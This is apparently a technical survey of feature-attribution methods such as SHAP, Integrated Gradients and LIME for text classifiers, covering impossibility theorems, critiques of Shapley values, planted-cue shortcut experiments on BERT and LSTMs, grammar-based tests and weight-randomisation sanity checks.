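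This model has no interactions on the log-odds scale, so the disagreement comes entirely from the logistic curve that converts log-odds to probability. When the average log-odds are positive, uncertainty about the features lowers the average probability, because the curve flattens as it approaches 1. Fixing one feature at its actual value removes some of that uncertainty, which raises the average probability. A feature slightly below its mean can therefore have a negative score for log-odds and a positive score for probability.

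The percentages may not carry over to text, where the features are words and classifiers are often very confident. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the user acts on, such as the probability of default for a bank estimating its losses. The Partition explainer does not convert the output by default, so its scores are on whatever scale the model returns.

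## Proofs that the scores cannot answer certain questions about a model

A positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature will raise the output or that removing it will lower the output, though people often read it that way. The invented classifiers for "not bad" and "not good" are counterexamples. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this reading can fail at any input, and that no other way of reading the scores would fix the problem.

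The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a weak form of linearity, which requires that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score of its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with random replacement of absent features both have these properties.

### Two models with one score

Take a model with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises steeply to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls:

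$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & x \le 0.5 \\ 2 - x & x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. For $g$, Integrated Gradients integrates a slope of 3 over the first half of the path and −1 over the second half, which gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The Shapley value is also 1, because adding the only feature changes the output from 0 to 1. Both methods also give $f$ a score of 1, but raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of $f$ to 1.1 and lowers that of $g$ to 0.9.

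Two models can also respond identically to small changes around the input and get different scores. Suppose a third model falls from 3 at $x = 0$ to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and equals $f$ from there on. It is identical to $f$ near the input, but its score is 1 − 3 = −2.

With one feature, completeness alone makes the score equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. A function can therefore behave in any way near the input and still receive any score, because its values farther away can be changed until the output at the baseline gives that score. Bilodeau and colleagues build such functions from straight pieces. To extend the construction to many features, they let the model depend on only one of them, and linearity guarantees that the score stays the same. The models in the proof therefore contain no interactions between features, whereas an interaction caused the problem in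 the "not good" classifier.

### The question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value. The user must use only the scores to choose between two candidate answers, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls.

This is a hypothesis test, with one answer as the null hypothesis and the other as the alternative. The specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the null hypothesis is true, that the user accepts it. The sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the alternative is true, that the user rejects the null hypothesis. A perfect test would have a value of 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, and someone who always rejects gets a sensitivity of 1 and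 a specificity of 0. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If a rule based on the scores correctly identifies every rising model at least 90 per cent of the time, there is a falling model that it correctly identifies at most 10 per cent of the time. Guessing "rising" at random 90 per cent of the time, without using the scores, achieves the same rates.

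The proof uses two models whose scores match on every feature, but the question has opposite answers for the two models. A user who has only the scores must treat both models alike, so the probability of answering correctly for one equals the probability of answering wrongly for the other. This holds however the user combines the scores of all the features. In the published proof, all the scores are zero for both models.

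The construction relies on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around its actual value, and the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. If the baseline is a set of training examples, only one of them needs to lie outside it. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions with the chosen behaviour near the input and straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of modest size can represent such functions exactly. Linear models are not rich enough, and for them the user can get the right answer from the scores. The proof still works if the model's steepness is limited.

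In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot Be Robust* (2022), Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven had proved that a method whose scores vary continuously with the input can give wrong advice near the decision boundary, where the right advice switches. Their result is narrower than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which applies at every input.

Users do draw conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* article on eligibility for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on the overall survival result. But a criterion with a large effect can also have a Shapley value near zero.

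### Where the gradient does better

The plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness or use a baseline, distinguishes $f$ from $g$ because their slopes at the input are 1 and −1. Even on the saturated function, the gradient of zero correctly indicates that a small change in the input will not change the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues present this advantage as a formal result: for a small enough neighbourhood of the input, the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The size of the neighbourhood has to depend on the model, although they appear to claim that one size works for all models. A model can be flat at the input and start rising just beyond it, so the gradient is zero even though the output changes within the neighbourhood. The advantage is therefore guaranteed only for very small changes. It matters less for text than for a table of measurements,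 because replacing one word with another is seldom a small change.

### How often the sign misleads

The theorem covers the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over a very simple class of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is a fixed whole number of at least 2 and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The input is 1, and the average of $X^n$ over the baseline distribution lies between 1/2 and 1. They conclude that the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

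With $n = 2$, $a = 1$ and baselines with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the model is $x^2 - x$. Its output is 0 at the input and averages 0.6 over the baselines, so the score is −0.6. The slope at the input is $2x - 1 = 1$, so raising $x$ raises the output.

The calculation's 25 per cent figure depends on setting the average of the baselines to zero, which the stated conditions do not require. If the only baseline is 0.8 and $n = 2$, the conditions still hold, but the score is $0.36a - 0.2$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs then differ only when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 0.556, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. The 25 per cent figure therefore shows that frequent errors do not require an unusual model, but it is not a general error rate. Moving the baseline closer to the input can nearly remove the problem.

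### Ten networks for each dataset

Trained networks are not drawn at random from a class of polynomials, so training might not produce the functions the proof relies on. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues used five data tables (on wine, credit approval, chess endings, proteins and the age of shellfish) and three collections of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and computed scores on twenty test examples.

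They tested whether the scores could answer two questions. The first was whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, which matters for recourse, meaning what a person could change to get a better decision. The second was whether the output varies unusually strongly when a feature changes, which matters for detecting spurious features, cues such as a watermark on an X-ray that a model ought to ignore. To get the true answers, they made twenty copies of each example, moved the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and ran the network. They then tried forty thresholds on the scores and compared the rates of true and false positives at each one.

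SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline with every feature at its minimum usually gave better results than an all-zero baseline, but both were often near chance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which look only at the neighbourhood of the input, did much better than chance on some of the tables. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME fits a linear model to the outputs around it. Neighbourhood sizes between 1 and 50 per cent of the range gave similar results.

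All the methods performed near chance on images. This is weaker evidence against completeness than the results on tables, because the three methods without completeness did no better. The features were ten individual pixels chosen at random, and a network's response to a slight change in one pixel may be too small and irregular for any of these scores to predict.

The tables support the theorem better. On the same networks and the same questions, local methods sometimes found usable information where SHAP and Integrated Gradients found almost none. But the questions were local, which favoured the local methods. A question about replacing the whole input with the baseline would have favoured Integrated Gradients, whose scores sum to the exact answer.

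### What carries over to words

Bilodeau and colleagues did not test a language model, and there seems to be no published replication of their experiment on one. Their proof also assumes a feature that varies continuously. They state that the same argument works for discrete features with more than a few possible values but requires heavier notation, and they do not write it out.

The bent line needs an input with more than two values, so it doesn't apply to a word that can only be present or masked. In a text of one word, the Shapley value is the effect of masking that word. In a text of two words, interactions between the words can have the same effect as the bend. The two "not good" classifiers in the previous section have identical Shapley values, but deleting "good" raises the first classifier's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers the second's from 0.1 to 0.05. Nobody could therefore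 tell from the Shapley values whether deleting "good" would raise or lower the probability, even though that deletion was one of those used to compute them.

The scores also cannot show what would happen if a word were replaced with a different one. Suppose a user computes Shapley values for "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", using a mask token for absent words, and wants to know how the output would change if "superb" became "decent". None of the masked texts contains "decent", so two models could give the same outputs on all of them, and therefore have the same scores, even if one treats "decent" as praise and the other as an insult. Integrated Gradients also uses the model's gradients at vectors between the mask and "superb", but two models can match everywhere along that path and still respond differently to "decent".

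For Integrated Gradients, the theorem applies almost literally to the numbers in an embedding, because they are continuous. But it then concerns whether the output would rise if one coordinate of the vector for "superb" rose slightly, which is not what readers of a heat-map want to know.

Real language models may behave more regularly than the theorem allows for. A sentiment model trained on thousands of reviews probably treats "decent" somewhat like "good", and a user who relies on that knowledge is using more than the scores. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires only that the extra information come from outside the scores. The theorem also does not cover SHAP with conditional replacement. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for that version, but it would need a different proof.

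### Asking the model directly

If the question is what happens to the output when a feature changes, one can change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a test with a guarantee. It samples $n$ random values of a feature within a distance $\delta$ and looks for a change in the output. If the output can never change by more than $L$ times the change in the feature, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

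$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If $L = 1$, the feature changes by up to 0.05 and the effect is 0.01, each run of the model has a 40 per cent chance of detecting the effect, so five runs detect it about 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it is roughly 20,000.

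The same approach works for text when the question is narrow. Running the model once shows how the output changes when "decent" replaces "superb", and with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, 30,000 runs cover every replacement in that position. Two positions have 900 million combinations, so broad questions about groups of words still need sampling or some other shortcut. Scores can help a user choose which words to test, but once the user has named a specific change, running the model takes less computation and is more reliable than computing and interpreting scores.

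### Irrelevant features with high scores

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues against Shapley values using a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if keeping their values fixed guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

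One example model has three yes/no features. If $x_1 = 1$, the model outputs $x_2$, and if $x_1 = 0$, it outputs $x_3$. At the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. Fixing $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ guarantees this output, and no other minimal set of features does, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. When absent features are averaged over all their possible values, the Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are −1/4, −3/8 and +1/8, so the irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score. At the input (1, 1, 1), $x_1$ is relevant but its score is 0.

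An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score in absolute terms, as *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows with a decision tree that has four features. To see how this can happen, suppose a spam filter flags a message if the sender is unknown and the message contains at least one of three suspicious words, and suppose all sixteen combinations of these features are equally common. The filter lets through a message from an unknown sender that contains none of the words. The sender is irrelevant to this result, because a message with none of the words passes whether or not the sender is known. Yet the unknown sender has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, about +0.27, compared with about −0.23 for the absence of each word.

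The score of +0.27 correctly reflects that, among all possible messages, this filter's rule is more likely to classify those from unknown senders as spam. But a user who wants to know why this message got through, and looks first at the feature with the largest score, will be looking at one that had no effect on the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva have a strong case against using the ranking this way, and a weaker one against using the scores to describe average effects.

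These are exact Shapley values, so more samples would not help. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three, but does not establish how often trained models resemble them. Scores that software estimates by sampling have further errors. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP library's rankings with the exact ones for small decision trees on six datasets, the order was entirely correct in 113 of 3,200 cases.

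### Blaming the value function

An obvious reply is that the value function is at fault. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up to the original criticism, lists the existence of other definitions as a possible objection. The critics have since accepted much of this reply. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argue in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that Shapley's formula is sound and that the misleading scores come solely from the value functions used with it. *The Explanation Game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion.

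The same flaw can appear when absent features take a baseline value instead of being averaged over their possible values. With a baseline of 0, the scores in the three-feature example at (1, 0, 1) become −1/2, 0 and +1/2. The relevant $x_2$ now scores 0 because it equals its baseline value, while the irrelevant $x_3$ scores as high as $x_1$ in absolute value.

The proposed replacements borrow from the study of voting power, where a voter matters only if their vote can change the result. A value function in this style is 1 if the features in a set guarantee the predicted class and 0 if they do not. For the spam filter, the resulting scores are 1/3 for the absence of each word and 0 for the unknown sender. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires that a feature's score be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

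The repaired scores add up to 1 instead of the change in the logit, and they no longer show which words push towards the other class. They are also hard to compute. In their first paper, Huang and Marques-Silva had argued that if P and NP differ, as is widely conjectured, no quick method can give correct scores even for a fairly simple family of logical circuits. For text, fixing five words of a nine-word review leaves about $8 \times 10^{17}$ ways to fill the other four positions from a vocabulary of 30,000, which is too many to check. Some absurd filling would probably change the model's prediction anyway. Very few words would then count as irrelevant, which makes the original objection less pressing for language models and the repaired scores less informative.

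### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim to prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the model's own scores, and a stable one stays the same after retraining. "Complete" has a new meaning here, which is that the ranking puts every feature above or below every other.

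The proof's main premise is the Rashomon property, which holds if two models are about equally good but rank two correlated features in opposite orders. If the features are income and debt, a faithful ranking must place income above debt for one model and debt above income for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. Only a tie satisfies both requirements, and a ranking with a tie is not complete.

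The argument is valid, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean cannot check whether real training produces such pairs of models, so how much the result matters in practice depends on evidence that it does. They report that feature rankings were unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, and consider this an underestimate because their survey could easily miss moderate instability. For two interchangeable features, retraining should reverse the order half the time. For boosted decision trees, a common method for tabular data, they also derive that one of two features with correlation $\rho$ gets about $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other, or 2.8 times at a correlation of 0.8. That derivation needs further assumptions about how the trees distribute their splits.

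None of this shows that the scores are wrong for a particular model. Caraker and colleagues write that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. They also study global importance, such as a feature's average absolute score over a whole dataset, rather than the scores for a single prediction. If a bank wants to explain one refusal by the only credit model it uses, the existence of another model with the opposite ranking is irrelevant.

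Disagreement between retrained models matters when someone reads a ranking as a fact about the data or the world. If half of twenty retrained credit models put income first and half put the ratio of debt to income first, we can't safely conclude from any one of them that income matters most for repayment. The same caution applies to a researcher who fine-tunes one classifier on reviews and concludes from its scores that "Hong" matters more than "Kong".

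The proposed remedy is to average the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models. According to Caraker and colleagues, this brings the rate of reversals below 1 per cent, except among truly interchangeable features, which tie. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce and can misrepresent the one model that made the decision, so it would be unsuitable for explaining a single prediction.

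The 2022 theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is about what users cannot learn from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. The article also misdescribes the theorem as a proof that no method can have both properties.

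## Experiments in which the decisive words are known

The proofs show that attribution scores can mislead, but not how often they do so for trained text classifiers. Measuring that requires knowing which words a model relied on, and ordinary text doesn't come with that information. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues at Google Research, gives an example of attribution methods disagreeing about a word. When a BERT classifier judged the sentiment of a film review, the token "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from the size of the gradient, the lowest from LIME, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspects that the classifier judges films by the names in them would not know which score to believe.

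To know which word is decisive, researchers add an invented token to some of the training texts, make it determine the label, and confirm that the trained model follows it. A faithful explanation should then rank that token first. Sarpong and Commey note that this provides a controlled reference for what the model relies on, which human annotations alone cannot provide.

### Planting the cue

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue, using tokens that did not occur in the original data.

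- Single token: the label is 0 if the text contains #0 and 1 if it contains #1.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 determines the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the label.

Under the ordered-pair rule, "The plot #1 is thin but the acting #0 is superb" has the label 1. The two-token cues imitate patterns that classifiers learn from real reviews, such as "3 out of 10", where "3" means little on its own.

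To make a synthetic example, Bastings and colleagues took a random text from the dataset, inserted the tokens of a randomly chosen cue at random positions, and set the label to match the cue, whatever the text said. These examples enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent. For the two-token cues, they also put one token into some original texts without changing the labels, so a model could not succeed by recognising only one. They used SST2, IMDB and Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9 per cent are toxic. For each combination of dataset and cue, they trained a BERT classifier and an LSTM.

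They then checked that the models had learned the cues, using test sets in which every text contained one. The models trained with cues labelled at least 99.7 per cent of these texts correctly. Models trained only on the original data got 50 per cent, no better than guessing, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. On ordinary texts, training with the cues lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

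Two metrics compare each method's ranking of the tokens with the answer key. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, where $k$ is 1 for a single-token cue and 2 for a pair. Mean rank is the average rank of the cue's lowest-ranked token. If the two tokens of a pair rank first and ninth, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 9.

### Integrated Gradients on BERT

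The table gives precision for BERT. The eight configurations of Integrated Gradients differ in baseline (zero or mask), the output explained (logit or probability), and number of steps (100 or 1,000). The four with a zero baseline had identical results, so they share a row. Gradient norm is the length of a token's gradient vector. The LIME row uses 3,000 altered texts in which the unknown-word token replaces removed words. The chance figures come from the LSTM tests.

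| Method | SST2 single | SST2 context | SST2 ordered | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB ordered | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, zero, either output, 100 or 1,000 steps | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| IG, mask, logit, 100 steps | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
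| IG, mask, logit, 1,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| IG, mask, probability, 100 steps | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| IG, mask, probability, 1,000 steps | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
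| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Chance | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Every configuration did far better than chance, but Integrated Gradients matched the gradient norm only once, on single tokens in IMDB with the mask baseline and the logit. On the token-in-context cue in IMDB, a reader would have had to go through about 110 tokens on average to find both parts of the cue using the best configuration, compared with 2 using the gradient norm.

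For the logit, replacing the zero baseline with masks raised the average precision over the nine tests from 0.44 to 0.65. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered it to 0.43 with 100 steps. Using 1,000 steps added less than 0.01 for the logit and 0.03 for the probability. A padding baseline averaged 0.36 for the logit, lower than the zero baseline, which agrees with Enguehard's finding that masks beat padding.

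Switching from the logit to the probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, $p(1-p)$, so it can't change a ranking by the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many points along a path, and this factor differs from point to point. It is largest where the classifier is undecided, so a short stretch of the path may determine most of each score. This would also explain why extra steps helped mainly with the probability.

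### Large scores with the wrong sign

With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients matched gradient × input in all nine BERT tests, probably because BERT rescales its input vectors, so shrinking one hardly changes the output until it reaches zero. The gradients along the path are nearly multiples of the gradient at the actual input, so adding them up gives almost the same ranking as using that gradient alone. The LSTM does not rescale its input vectors, and the two methods gave different results for it.

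The cue often seems to have received a large score with the wrong sign. For single tokens in IMDB, the cue ranked first in 59 per cent of reviews with the zero baseline, but its mean rank across all reviews was 105. Its mean rank in the other 41 per cent must therefore have been about 255, close to the bottom for reviews that averaged about 200 to 250 tokens. The misses were much smaller with the mask baseline and the logit on SST2, where the cue's mean rank was 2.

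The gradient norm is never negative, so this mistake can't occur with it. Some earlier work instead averaged the gradient over the embedding dimensions, which lets opposite signs cancel. Averaging lowered precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

For the LSTM, the order was nearly reversed. Integrated Gradients, computed on the logit with a zero baseline, had the highest average precision of any method, 0.88, compared with 0.61 for the gradient norm. On two-token cues the norm scored between 0.50 and 0.56, mostly because it ranked one token highly and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. They trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

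Integrated Gradients can score a precision of 0.5 on a pair without being wrong. The answer key lists both tokens at the top, but the method can satisfy every axiom while assigning the entire attribution to one of two jointly necessary features, as it does for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. The single-token results are therefore the clearest evidence against it. On BERT, they range from 0.27 to 0.99 depending on the dataset and configuration.

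### SHAP and planted cues

Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. Of the methods they tested, LIME is the most similar to KernelSHAP, but the two weight the altered texts differently, so LIME's good results may not hold for KernelSHAP.

Even exact Shapley values would not always rank a decisive cue first. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "superb", 1 for the cue #1, 1 for both, and 0 for neither. Whichever is added first gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders gives each a score of ½, even though the cue would override the text of any review. If the cue is #0 and the classifier outputs −1 whenever it is present, "superb" scores ½ and the cue −1½. An answer key for SHAP is therefore more reliable when the cue contradicts the text. Bastings and colleagues also ran their methods on test sets with such contradictions and got very similar results.

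Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested SHAP on images. They randomly reassigned the labels of bird photographs, so that the birds could not predict the label, and then altered the photographs in one class, for example by adding a watermark. Any accurate classifier had to use the alteration. The random labels matter because a model may not use a planted feature if other features are enough to predict the label. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds on different backgrounds, Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier could be accurate using either the animal or the background, so attributions could not be checked against the background.

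SHAP did best of the five methods tested on images. But when the altered region covered 40 per cent of the image and should have received nearly all of the total score, SHAP gave it only 69 per cent on average. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that one was absent, although a classifier can use either fact.

For text, Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights and models that select words before classifying the text, but not SHAP or Integrated Gradients. In one experiment, they changed the articles in beer reviews to "the" or "a" depending on the label. The model was over 97 per cent accurate, but the articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words, received only 8.6 per cent of the attention.

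*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) applies SHAP to text. SHAP scored 0.692 and LIME 0.546 in a test that counts an explanation as correct if it points to material associated with the predicted class. The test assumes that the detector relied on this material, but a detector could reach the right answer from something else. The result therefore favours SHAP, but is weaker evidence than a test with a planted cue would give.

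### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers can also plant a cue without inventing a token. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) trained text classifiers to make systematic errors without altering the texts, then checked whether explanations recovered the bias. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as cues. They shortened IMDB reviews to two sentences and swapped names so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) on these reviews.

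When the names appeared in only about 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, replacing the original actor with the "negative" one still cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 per cent. Using the "positive" actor cut accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 per cent. When the names appeared in 1 per cent of the training reviews, they overrode almost everything else.

Eshuijs and colleagues then scored each of 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the "negative" actor and once with a random name. They measured how well the scores separated the two sets of names. Integrated Gradients did worse than LIME at every frequency of the cue, and worse than their own method, which traces the output of particular attention heads back to tokens. They used the absolute values of the scores, so wrong signs cannot explain the result.

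This experiment resembles a real audit more closely than one with invented tokens, but the correct scores are known less exactly. More than half of the positive reviews kept their correct label despite the "negative" actor, so the name's influence must have varied between reviews, and a faithful score would vary with it. Eshuijs and colleagues also tested reviews without planted names. Across these reviews, the top five words from Integrated Gradients included 16 from a list of strongly positive and negative terms, while those from LIME included 29. This comparison measures plausibility, since nobody knows how much the model used those words.

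*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests SHAP and Integrated Gradients on internal features of GPT-2 Small instead of words. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activations into more interpretable parts. Using 100 minimal pairs, whose members differ only by a known edit, the paper tests whether the scores rank the edited features above randomly chosen ones. It reports AUROC, the probability that an edited feature outranks a random one, so 0.5 is chance.

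SHAP and Integrated Gradients both reached 0.792 when the edit inserted a signal, but fell to between 0.509 and 0.520 when it removed one. The drop is consistent with the trouble that image methods had with missing watermarks. A heat map of words likewise cannot highlight a word that is absent from the text, even if its absence decided the prediction.

Both studies used models far smaller than current systems. They extend the earlier results to another architecture, but the ranking of methods changed so much between BERT and the LSTM that it would be rash to assume the same methods would rank highest on a model hundreds of times larger.

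### Expected words as an answer key

Grammar can identify the word that should decide a prediction, without researchers having to insert one. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular because "consultant" is, so an explanation of a singular prediction should favour "consultant" over "parents". In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) built tests from agreement between verbs and nouns, and between pronouns and the people they refer to. An explanation passes if the highest-scoring noun matches the form the model predicted. When the model predicts the wrong form, the explanation has to favour a noun that would account for the mistake.

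The experiments used three language models: an LSTM, a related recurrent network called a QRNN, and a 16-layer transformer. The table gives the share of cases that each method passed on the transformer. The verb and pronoun tests both used constructed sentences and natural text, which came from newspapers for the verb tests and from longer documents for the pronoun tests.

| Method | Verbs, natural text | Verbs, constructed | Pronouns, natural text | Pronouns, constructed |
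|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |

Integrated Gradients beat gradient × input in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients in eight of the twelve, including all four on the transformer. The gradient norm, which won clearly on BERT, did much worse than gradient × input in Ding and Koehn's preliminary trials. The norm's two results are compatible. Finding a planted cue requires knowing only which tokens matter, while the agreement test also requires knowing which form of the verb a noun supports, which the norm cannot show because it has no sign.

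An expected word is weaker evidence than a planted one because other words may also have influenced the model's prediction. Ding and Koehn give the example of "At the polling station people", followed by "vote". "People" requires a plural verb, but "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". To limit this problem, they replaced the model's last layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, or only masculine or feminine.

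The replacement does not guarantee that the model follows grammar. In one sentence about "the fact that this happened two years ago", the model correctly predicted a singular verb, and all three methods gave the highest score to "recovery", a singular noun that was not the subject. The model may have relied on "recovery", or all three methods may have been wrong. The sentence counts as a pass in either case, because "recovery" is also singular. Ding and Koehn therefore call this a test of plausibility.

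A separate test of faithfulness replaces nouns with others of the same gender or number and correlates the attribution scores before and after. "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because" should produce similar scores if the next word is "she". On the transformer, the average correlations were between 0.48 and 0.54 for Integrated Gradients, compared with 0.60 to 0.78 for SmoothGrad. A low correlation suggests that the scores may be unfaithful, though the model itself may treat "nun" and "woman" somewhat differently.

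*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) controls the texts more tightly. Wilming and colleagues wrote male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences, such as "She touches the heart of her Aunt" and "He touches the heart of his Aunt", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the gendered words differ, so only they can predict the label. But a model might use "she" and ignore "her", and an explanation that faithfully showed this would score lower, because the benchmark counts both words as important. Explanations matched the gendered words better when BERT's embeddings had also been retrained. Retraining changes the model, so the improvement does not necessarily mean that the attribution methods became more accurate.

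### Why failure is more informative than success

A single token that decides the label is about the easiest target for an attribution method. In an ordinary review, the evidence is spread over many words, some of which reverse the meaning of others. If Integrated Gradients ranks a decisive token first in only 29 per cent of short sentences, there is little reason to trust the same configuration on subtler predictions by the same model.

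Success in these tests is weaker evidence than failure, because a method can find the cue without being faithful. The invented tokens occur nowhere in the original data, so a program that ranked tokens by rarity would probably find them every time without running the model. Their embeddings may also be unusual, since the model learned them only from the texts in which researchers had put them. The gradient norm uses the model, but its near-perfect results on BERT could depend partly on these unusual embeddings. Comparing a planted name with a random one, as Eshuijs and colleagues did, guards against these problems better, because both are ordinary names in the same position.

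Before a real audit, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a model that must use a known cue and checking whether the chosen method highlights it. For text, the cue should resemble the one the auditor suspects the model is using, such as a name or a numerical rating, because results for one kind of cue may not hold for another. On the LSTM, gradient × input found every single-token cue in IMDB, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the cue depended on a second token.

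## Tests with randomised weights and labels

Planting a cue requires new training texts and a newly trained model. A simpler check is to replace an existing model's weights with random numbers and see whether the scores change. If the heat-map of a film review stays the same, it cannot reflect anything the classifier learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) developed this check and a related one for image classifiers. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure of similarity, and the paper did not test SHAP, though later authors sometimes cite it as evidence that most attribution methods fail.

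### How the tests work

The weight test has four steps.

1. Compute the scores for an input with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the scores again for the same input.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Measure how similar each new set of scores is to the original set.

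A variant of this test randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others, to show which layers the scores depend on.

The label test shuffles the labels of the training data so that they are unrelated to the images. A second network of the same design then trains on the shuffled data until it gets more than 95 per cent of the training examples right. It can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If both networks produce the same scores for a test image, the scores can't reflect any relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis from a CT scan. If the explanation stays the same after a network trains on randomly assigned diagnoses, it did not explain the original diagnosis.

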